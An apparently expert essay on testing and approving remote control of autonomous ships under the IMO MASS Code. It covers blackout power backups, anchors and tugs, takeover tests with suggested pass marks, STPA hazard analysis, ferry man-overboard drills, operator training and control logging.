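The greatest difficulty is that a blackout can cut the remote operator off from the ship just when it needs help. This happens if the antenna, modem, onboard network or control computer runs only on main power.

IMO's condition is that the connection should survive a single failure (17.2.5). Two satellite terminals from different companies may not meet it if both draw power from the same switchboard, because a single loose wire can stop both.

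Under Chapter 24 of the Code, machinery and electrical installations should be sufficient for remote and autonomous functions in normal operation, fallback states and emergencies (24.2.3). Paragraph 24.2.4 adopts the SOLAS emergency periods for essential systems, but these cover services that a crew would need, such as lights and radios. SOLAS does not list a link for remote control among them, so a company and its flag state should agree in writing that the link counts as essential.

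The emergency generator alone does not solve the problem. A computer or satellite terminal that loses power for even a second has to restart, which can take minutes. The link and control systems therefore need batteries that take over without any gap. How large these batteries have to be depends on how long they must last. If the equipment draws 2 kilowatts, which is only an assumption, the figures are:

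| Time without other power | Energy needed |
|---|---|
| 45 seconds | 0.025 kilowatt-hours |
| 30 minutes | 1 kilowatt-hour |
| 18 hours | 36 kilowatt-hours |
| 3 days | 144 kilowatt-hours |

Batteries need very little energy to cover the gap until the emergency generator starts. Covering eighteen hours takes about half the capacity of a large electric car's battery, which is still practical on a ship. Three days is a more realistic target for a ship in mid-ocean, because a tug may be that far away and no engineers are on board to make repairs. The ship could make its batteries last longer by turning off the video and sending only its position and a short status report every few minutes.

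These batteries should be in a different compartment from the main switchboard, with their own cables to the equipment. They should also be able to close the breakers and start a generator, so that the operator can restore power as well as monitor the blackout.

### Split power and automatic restart

It is better still if a single fault cannot black out the whole ship. One way is to divide the power system into two halves, each with its own generator, transformer, fuel pumps and steering pump. The Dali's low-voltage switchboard could be split in two, but in normal use the halves were connected and one transformer supplied both. If each half had used its own transformer, the loose wire would probably have stopped only half the pumps.

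The drawback is that two lightly loaded generators burn more fuel than one heavily loaded one. A ship could therefore run the two halves of its electrical system separately near land and connect them in open ocean. The main engine is harder to duplicate because most large cargo ships have only one. The NTSB has asked the US Coast Guard to study whether such ships could keep propulsion and steering in confined waters by some other means.

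Splitting the system does not protect against a fault that affects both halves. On the Viking Sky, lubricating oil was low in every running engine. NSIA thinks the ship might have blacked out even with its fourth generator available, if that generator's engine had also been low on oil. Bad fuel or a software error could also disable both halves, so at least one power source should share as little as possible with the others.

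Automatic restart is the cheapest improvement for a ship like the Dali, which already had most of the equipment. The designer should ensure that every pump the generators need restarts automatically, and the ROC should confirm before departure that every switch is in automatic. The emergency generator could also start while its damper is still opening and raise an alarm if the damper sticks, as the NTSB describes.

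Automatic restart has limits. If a short circuit caused the blackout, reconnecting the power could start a fire, so the system should keep the faulty section disconnected and restore power only to the rest. An engine with no oil will stop again as soon as it starts. After two or three failed attempts, the system should save its remaining compressed air and battery charge until an operator has found the cause.

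### Anchors and tugs

A ship that cannot restore its power needs some way to stop drifting. IMO calls for remote or autonomous anchoring in paragraph 23.2.5, but this can work in a blackout only if the anchor release does not depend on main power. A small battery or stored hydraulic pressure could open the brake and let the anchor drop under its own weight.

Releasing the anchor remotely could be faster than sending someone to the bow. On the Dali, almost two minutes passed between the pilot's order and the sound of the chain, partly because the bosun could not open the brake at first. But the NTSB doubts that an immediate release would have changed the outcome, because too little distance was left and braking the chain at that speed would have been dangerous for the bosun. A remotely controlled brake would at least have kept him out of danger.

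The Viking Sky's crew dropped both anchors, each with about 275 metres of chain, but the storm dragged them along the seabed. Designers should therefore not rely on anchors in a storm, just as they should not rely on them in deep water or at high speed.

A tug can help in more places, if it is close enough. The Dali's tugs had let go about 17 minutes before the blackout, which was normal practice in Baltimore. When the pilot called for help, one was 3.5 nautical miles away and would have needed 16 minutes to return. Ports could require crewless ships to keep an escort tug, a type built to work with ships at higher speeds, until they pass the last vulnerable bridge. The tug's crew could then act without power or data from the ship.

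Farther out, a tug has to find the ship and attach a line to it. SOLAS has long required large tankers to carry emergency towing equipment at both ends, and IMO's paragraph 23.2.4 applies the same regulation to all MASS. If there is no other quick way to deploy the equipment, remote commands or the ship's software should be able to activate it. The ship could drop a floating line from its stern for the tug to pick up.

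A boarding team might be another quick option in calm weather, but not in a storm like the one at Hustadvika, where the captain thought it too dangerous even to transfer people to other vessels. Without its engines, that ship would have gone aground before the first tug arrived. A crewless ship should therefore release its towing line early, while it still has power and a link. If it has neither by the time the tug arrives, the tug's crew will need a release they can reach from their own deck.

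## Testing the arrangements before and during service

Most of the arrangements described so far need people, software and equipment in several places to work together at short notice. The flag state, or a classification society acting on its behalf, has to judge whether they will, usually before the ship has had a real emergency. The MASS Code sets out a process for approving a ship, but it contains few pass marks and no takeover time in seconds.

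### From concept to certificate

The company seeking approval works through five steps with the flag state, and the steps may overlap. The last column of the table suggests what an assessor could look for in a handover or override.

| Step | What the company provides | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary design development | Concept of Operations, outline risk assessment | Who takes over each function, and from where |
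| Preliminary design approval | Full risk assessment, task allocation summary, test plan | A test for every transfer and fallback |
| Testing | Simulations, system tests, full-scale trials | Results for failed transfers as well as normal ones |
| Final approval | Final design documents and test reports | Operating limits no wider than the tests |
| Operation | Surveys, and a new risk assessment after changes | New software, new procedures, more ships per centre |

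IMO leaves the company and the flag state to agree on detailed criteria for judging whether the ship is as safe as a conventional one. A flag state with few specialists may therefore accept whatever criteria the company proposes.

The task allocation summary can be used for an early check with almost no effort. IMO wants it to be detailed enough for an assessor to evaluate the operators' workload and the help they get in understanding a situation. By listing everyone the operator had to talk to, an assessor could have predicted the overload in the Stockholm ferry exercise run by Costa and colleagues.

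The test plan should cover verification, which checks that a system meets its technical requirements, and validation, which checks that it is safe and effective in real operation. A control switch that works in half a second passes verification but fails validation if operators cannot tell which functions they have received. IMO also wants the plan to consider wrong inputs and inputs that arrive in an unexpected order or at an unexpected time, such as a helm order from a station that has already given up control.

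Simulation normally comes before the full-scale trial. The flag state can issue provisional certificates once the individual systems have passed their tests and it has accepted any simulation results. These certificates let the ship start operating while trials continue, within an area and period the flag state sets. IMO says such trials should have extra protection, such as a different mode of operation from the final one.

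A crew on board can take over during trials, but their presence limits what can be tested on a ship that will later sail without a crew. Under the on-board rule, the master has to be on the ship during those trials, so nobody tests command from shore. An operator who knows an officer is on the bridge may also respond differently. The last trials should therefore take place with nobody on board, in sheltered water, with a boarding team in an escort boat.

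In IMarEST's *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice* (October 2026), Liam Talbot asks what evidence would show that a fallback remains safe. (IMarEST is a professional body for marine engineers and scientists.) Talbot wants to trace each requirement through the functions that satisfy it to the evidence and the people who accept it. For "ample time" in paragraph 8.7.4, this could mean linking the response deadline in each phase of the voyage to measured takeover times, and then to a named official who agreed that the margin was large enough.

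### A takeover request at a harbour entrance

The risk assessment should identify which failures to test. In an example from Neurohr and colleagues, an automated ship approaches a harbour where the shape of the basin makes berthing difficult. The ship has a crew on board, and an operator ashore can adjust the software's plan or control the ship directly.

They group the possible sources of danger into four types. The data link may fail, especially if there is no spare. A display may malfunction. The operator may misread the data or lack skill with the joystick. Finally, everything may work as designed and still be inadequate, which an assessor who looks only for broken parts will miss. For instance, the screen may give no clear warning that its picture of the harbour is out of date.

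Neurohr and colleagues compare 15 methods for the harbour analysis but do not carry it out. Four of the methods, including System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), can cover all four headings, some only with extensions. Analysts using STPA treat safety as a matter of control and look for ways an order could cause harm even if no component has failed.

*STPA analysis for safe operation of maritime autonomous surface ship* (2025), a study from South Korea, applies the method to ships in a degraded state. STPA distinguishes four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. Applied to the harbour, they might give these results:

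| What is wrong with the action | At the harbour entrance | A cause to test |
|---|---|---|
| It is missing | The ship leaves its approach line, and the software sends no request | A false satellite position that puts the ship on the line |
| It is harmful in the circumstances | A request interrupts a turn that the software could have finished | A camera fault lasting one second |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The request arrives 15 seconds before the ship reaches the quay | An alert queued behind video on a slow link |
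| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The software stops steering before anyone has accepted control | A program that treats the request as the handover |

The last row concerns the steering, because only a continuous action can stop too soon.

The Korean study found 31 unsafe control actions and 92 scenarios in which they could lead to losses. Only 10 of the scenarios are classed under human interaction, although the study concludes that operators' poor awareness and late responses are among the main risks. In the two scenarios of its worked example, a ship fails to start its backup propulsion and drifts into heavy traffic or towards shallow water. These scenarios describe consequences, but to design a test, an engineer also needs the causes, such as a valve that sticks or a sensor that still shows the engine running.

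### Five tests

The following programme covers the failures most likely to prevent a successful handover. The middle column comes from the MASS Code. The suggestions in the right-hand column have no official standing.

| Test | Criterion in the Code | Suggested pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced takeover request | Ample time and sufficient information (8.7.4) | A sound first order before the response deadline in 59 runs out of 59 |
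| Link cut during a transfer | Never two control locations, and no loss of control (18.2.5) | The same result wherever the cut comes, and no station shows an old control location as current |
| False and missed alarms | An alert when a critical system is about to leave its ODD (13.4.1) | No harmful override after a false alarm; a separate monitor starts the fallback after a missed one |
| Two ships in trouble | Dedicated operators until the emergency is over (13.4.3) | Each ship has its own operator before its response deadline |
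| Failure of the ROC | No unsafe state during failure or recovery (18.2.2) | The restored ROC gets control back only through a normal handover |

**Unannounced requests.** The test needs 59 runs because operators who succeeded only 95% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all of them (0.95^59 ≈ 0.048). Allowing one failure raises the number to 93. The calculation assumes independent runs, so it would be wrong to test one good operator 59 times. Twelve operators could each receive about five requests over three months, some late in a quiet night watch. The requests also give operators practice, so the result holds only if the company keeps testing them at a similar rate in service.

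Engineers should test the loss of the connection at each of the eight steps of the transfer by blocking messages to the ship, messages from the ship, and both, each once for a few seconds and once permanently. That makes 48 runs, which a computer can repeat after every software update. Operators in a ROC that has lost contact cannot know whether their last request reached the ship, so their screen should show the control location as unknown.

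**False and missed alarms.** Some runs should include an alert with no fault behind it, because operators who find a real fault behind every alert will learn to override every time. In others, the testers should introduce a fault and suppress the alert. They should also check that alerts reach the master, who should receive them at all times under paragraph 13.3. If a remote master sleeps at home, this includes testing the telephone during the night.

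To test how the centre handles emergencies on two ships at once, the testers could simulate a fire on one ship and, two minutes later, a steering failure on another. IMO says that abnormal conditions affecting more than one ship should count as alarms, the class of alert that needs immediate attention. The testers should run the test with the fewest staff the centre ever has on duty, because it is too easy to pass on a weekday morning, when managers and trainers are nearby.

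IMO defines an unsafe state, in part, as operating outside the envelope without being in a fallback state. When testing failure of the ROC, the tester can check the logs second by second for any time the ship met that definition. The test should include the return of power, because consoles that restart with old settings could send orders to a ship that somebody else now controls.

### Man-overboard drills on a ferry

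Tests like these can show that people followed a procedure without showing that it works. *Reframing Procedures and Teamwork for Man Overboard (MOB) Scenarios* (Bram, Costa and colleagues, 2025) compared adherence to the procedure with its effectiveness on MF Estelle, the ferry later used in the fire exercise. Three mariners took part in three drills, with a life vest in the water as the casualty. In two drills, one operator did everything on board with telephone support. In the third, one person worked on deck while another steered from a mock ROC.

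| Written procedure | What happened |
|---|---|
| Bring the ferry to the person, then prepare the rescue sling | The vest drifted away while the operator walked from the bridge to the deck, so the operator had to go back and forth |
| Stop the thrusters on the person's side | In one drill, someone stopped the wrong pair |
| Clip the sling to its pole | The operators used only a few of the clips, because a properly attached sling was almost impossible to release |
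| Telephone for help | In one drill, the telephone fell into the water during the call |

In the most relevant mistake, an operator used the ferry's automatic position-holding to stay near the vest, then went out on deck without pressing the emergency stop. The system restarted the thrusters, which pushed the vest away. This was a failed handover, because the operator acted as if the software no longer controlled the thrusters when it still did. The procedure included a step to prevent this, but someone doing three jobs had to remember it. A switch on the rescue gate that disables the nearest thrusters would be more reliable.

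The mariners also improvised well. They described each action aloud so the person on the telephone could notice a missed step. In the ROC drill, the deckhand called out the vest's bearing and distance because the operator could hardly find it on the cameras. The deckhand could stay at the gate because someone else was steering, but reaching the vest still took several attempts.

The drills show how much an assessor could miss by reading the procedure in an office, but three drills are too few to show which arrangement is faster, and a light vest drifts differently from a person. Bram and colleagues recommend preserving the crew's ability to adapt when tasks move ashore. An assessor could ask the crew to carry out each emergency procedure with the real equipment, and treat every departure from the written procedure as a reason to change either the procedure or the equipment.

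### What simulators cannot show

IMO says that simulation "should not replace full-scale testing". One reason is that a simulator includes only the faults and physical effects that someone programmed into it. In the ferry drills, Estelle's laser sensor did not detect the life vest, although the mariners said it can detect birds and canoeists. A programmer who knew it could detect birds would probably have made the simulated sensor detect the vest too.

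Simulators are also poor at reproducing months in which nothing happens, because participants know they have come for an exercise that will end by the afternoon. A simulator also cannot show whether an operator will hesitate to release gas when real people are on board.

A trial on a real vessel can also be misleading. The man-overboard drills had the same weakness as the later fire exercise, because the mock ROC was on Estelle's own bridge and the operator could feel the vessel move, as Bram and colleagues point out. In the handover trial in *Foundation models on the bridge*, the operators thought aloud while they worked. This is a good way to find out what confuses people, but talking can change how quickly they act, so their takeover times would be weak evidence for a time limit.

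It makes sense to use simulators for dangerous cases and for thousands of variations in timing, and to use sea trials to check whether the simulator's assumptions about sensors, links and ship handling are right. If a takeover takes 25 seconds in the simulator and 50 at sea, the company should correct the simulator before relying on its other results.

### Training and joint drills

Remote operators should at least meet the qualifications that the STCW Convention, the treaty on seafarers' training, requires for their level of responsibility. IMO also calls for training in remote operation and familiarisation with each ship. Under paragraph 14.4, the onboard crew and remote operators should train together for emergencies and system failures, and the ship's drills should include the ROC where appropriate.

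Under competency tables from the UK government, an operator can show competence in managing resources in a ROC, including setting priorities, through one or more of approved training, simulator training, practical training and an examination. Read literally, the tables could allow a written examination alone. That may be enough to test knowledge of procedures, but a company should want to see an operator divide a team between two simulated emergencies before putting that operator on watch.

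IMO does not say how often joint drills should take place. Under SOLAS, every crew member normally takes part in a fire drill and an abandon-ship drill each month. Suppose a ROC with five watch teams serves ten ships and holds one joint drill a month with each. Each team then averages two drills a month but practises with any given crew only about once every five months. The company should rotate the pairings deliberately so that no team and crew work together for the first time in a real fire.

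The exercise by Costa and colleagues is a good model for the content of a drill because one emergency led to the next and real firefighters took part. However, the researchers briefed everyone on the scenarios beforehand, which helps people learn but makes the exercise unsuitable for measuring how fast they respond. A company needs some drills with a briefing and some without. A joint drill could begin with a fire, cut the link after ten minutes and then declare the master unconscious, so that the participants have to settle who commands as well as who steers.

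For a crewless ship, the ROC should practise with tug crews, port firefighters and boarding teams. The Stockholm firefighters said they often handle several conversations at once on the way to an emergency and may be unable to absorb much detail, so the ROC should practise giving them the essentials in two or three sentences.

### Reconstructing who had control

After a failed test or an accident, investigators need to establish who could steer the ship at each moment. IMO says that logs should be detailed enough to reconstruct events, that data stored on board should survive an incident, and that investigators should be able to get it on request. The rules on voyage data recorders apply to every MASS.

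For each transfer, a useful log would contain:

- the function, the old and new holders, and the name of the master
- the times of the request, acceptance, switch and confirmation
- every order that the ship received, including those it rejected
- what each screen showed as the control location
- the state and delay of the link

The ROC's clock and the ship's clock have to agree. If the ROC's is three seconds behind, an order sent just after control switches will appear to have come before the switch, and investigators may blame the wrong person. The ship's record should settle the sequence of events, since the switch happens on board. The recorder also needs its own battery, because the Dali's recorder stopped capturing engine and rudder data during the blackout.

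The 30-day minimum is enough for an accident that everyone notices, but some faults take months to show. At 20 transfers a day and a kilobyte each, a year of basic transfer records is about 7 megabytes. Companies could easily keep these for the life of the ship and discard the video much sooner. An assessor could test the logs from a trial by giving them to someone who was not there and asking that person who had control at five chosen moments.

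### Adding a second ship

Approval depends on assumptions that may stop being true. If a company changes its systems or working methods enough to alter the Concept of Operations, it should repeat the affected part of the risk assessment. IMO's example, in paragraph 6.4.2, is adding a second ship to a ROC, after which a review of the approval "may be necessary".

When a remote operations centre (ROC) takes on a second ship, that ship will get its own survey, because a ROC needs a certificate for each ship it operates. The first ship could be overlooked because nothing about it has changed, even though its operator now has another ship to watch. IMO's examples of changes that call for an additional survey of the centre include a change to the Concept of Operations but not the addition of a ship. In the experiment by Veitch and colleagues, operators performed worse when they supervised three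 vessels instead of one, so a flag state has good reason to insist on a review.

The review could be fairly short. The company should repeat the unannounced requests on the first ship while the operator is also supervising the second, then run the test with both ships in trouble. It should also check whether the two ships' controls differ in ways that could cause mistakes, such as joysticks that respond differently. If the ships fly different flags, both governments should approve the centre's joint plan for its watches. Either government could set a maximum number of ships in the operating limits section of the centre's record.

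### Can rare emergencies prove anything?

A sceptic can object that this testing proves little because real emergencies are rare. Suppose a ship needs an emergency takeover once in ten years, and the flag state will tolerate one failed takeover in 200 ship-years. A fleet would have to sail for about 600 ship-years without a failed takeover to show with 95% confidence, from normal service alone, that it meets this limit. That would take twenty ships 30 years, and each major software update would arguably restart the count.

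Testers can shorten the wait by staging emergencies. If 59 staged takeovers all succeed, the company can claim with the same confidence that at least 95% of such takeovers will succeed. If each ship has one emergency every ten years, that means at most one failed takeover in 200 ship-years. This argument is strong for failures that people know how to stage, such as a cut cable or a stopped pump. But it assumes that real emergencies are no harder than staged ones and no more frequent than expected, and an autonomous ship may well have new kinds of emergency.

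Another response is to assess the safeguards instead of estimating how often things go wrong. EMSA says its Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) does not need such estimates. *The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current version. According to Neurohr and colleagues, RBAT combines the worst possible outcome, the ship's exposure to the conditions that make that outcome possible, and the effectiveness of the measures against it.

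This avoids inventing a probability for an event that has never happened, but someone still has to rate how effective a human takeover will be. Neurohr and colleagues say the tool accounts for response time and workload, yet in their comparison they mark it as not covering dangers that arise from the operator. They suggest pairing it with a human-factors method. Results from unannounced takeover tests would be a better basis for the rating than expert opinion alone.

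STPA does not need accident statistics either, but *STPA analysis for safe operation of maritime autonomous surface ship* acknowledges that the method may miss "unknown unknowns", because analysts have to define the controls and hazards first. The paper also describes data from ships in operation as extremely scarce.

Nobody has proved the safety of conventional crews in this way, as supporters of autonomous ships can fairly point out. The engineers on the Viking Sky had never practised a full blackout without a standby generator, although their ship had all its certificates. But a new design at first lacks two advantages of conventional shipping, which has a long record of accidents to learn from and owes much of its safety to people who improvised.

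Sharing data would help, especially data on routine overrides and near misses, which are much more common than accidents. Neurohr and colleagues propose a database of hazards that later projects could reuse, and many companies could pool their results during the experience-building phase. IMarEST warns that the industry may fragment if every company and regulator interprets the Code in its own way. If one company times a takeover from the alarm and another from the operator's acceptance, nobody can combine their figures. Companies may also be reluctant to publish failures that a competitor could quote to a customer.

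Until there is more evidence, a flag state can limit what it approves. It might begin with coastal passages in daylight, one ship per operator and a tug nearby, then relax one limit at a time after an agreed number of successful tests. It should also decide in advance which results would make it tighten the limits again, because this decision will be harder once a company has planned its schedule around the looser limits.
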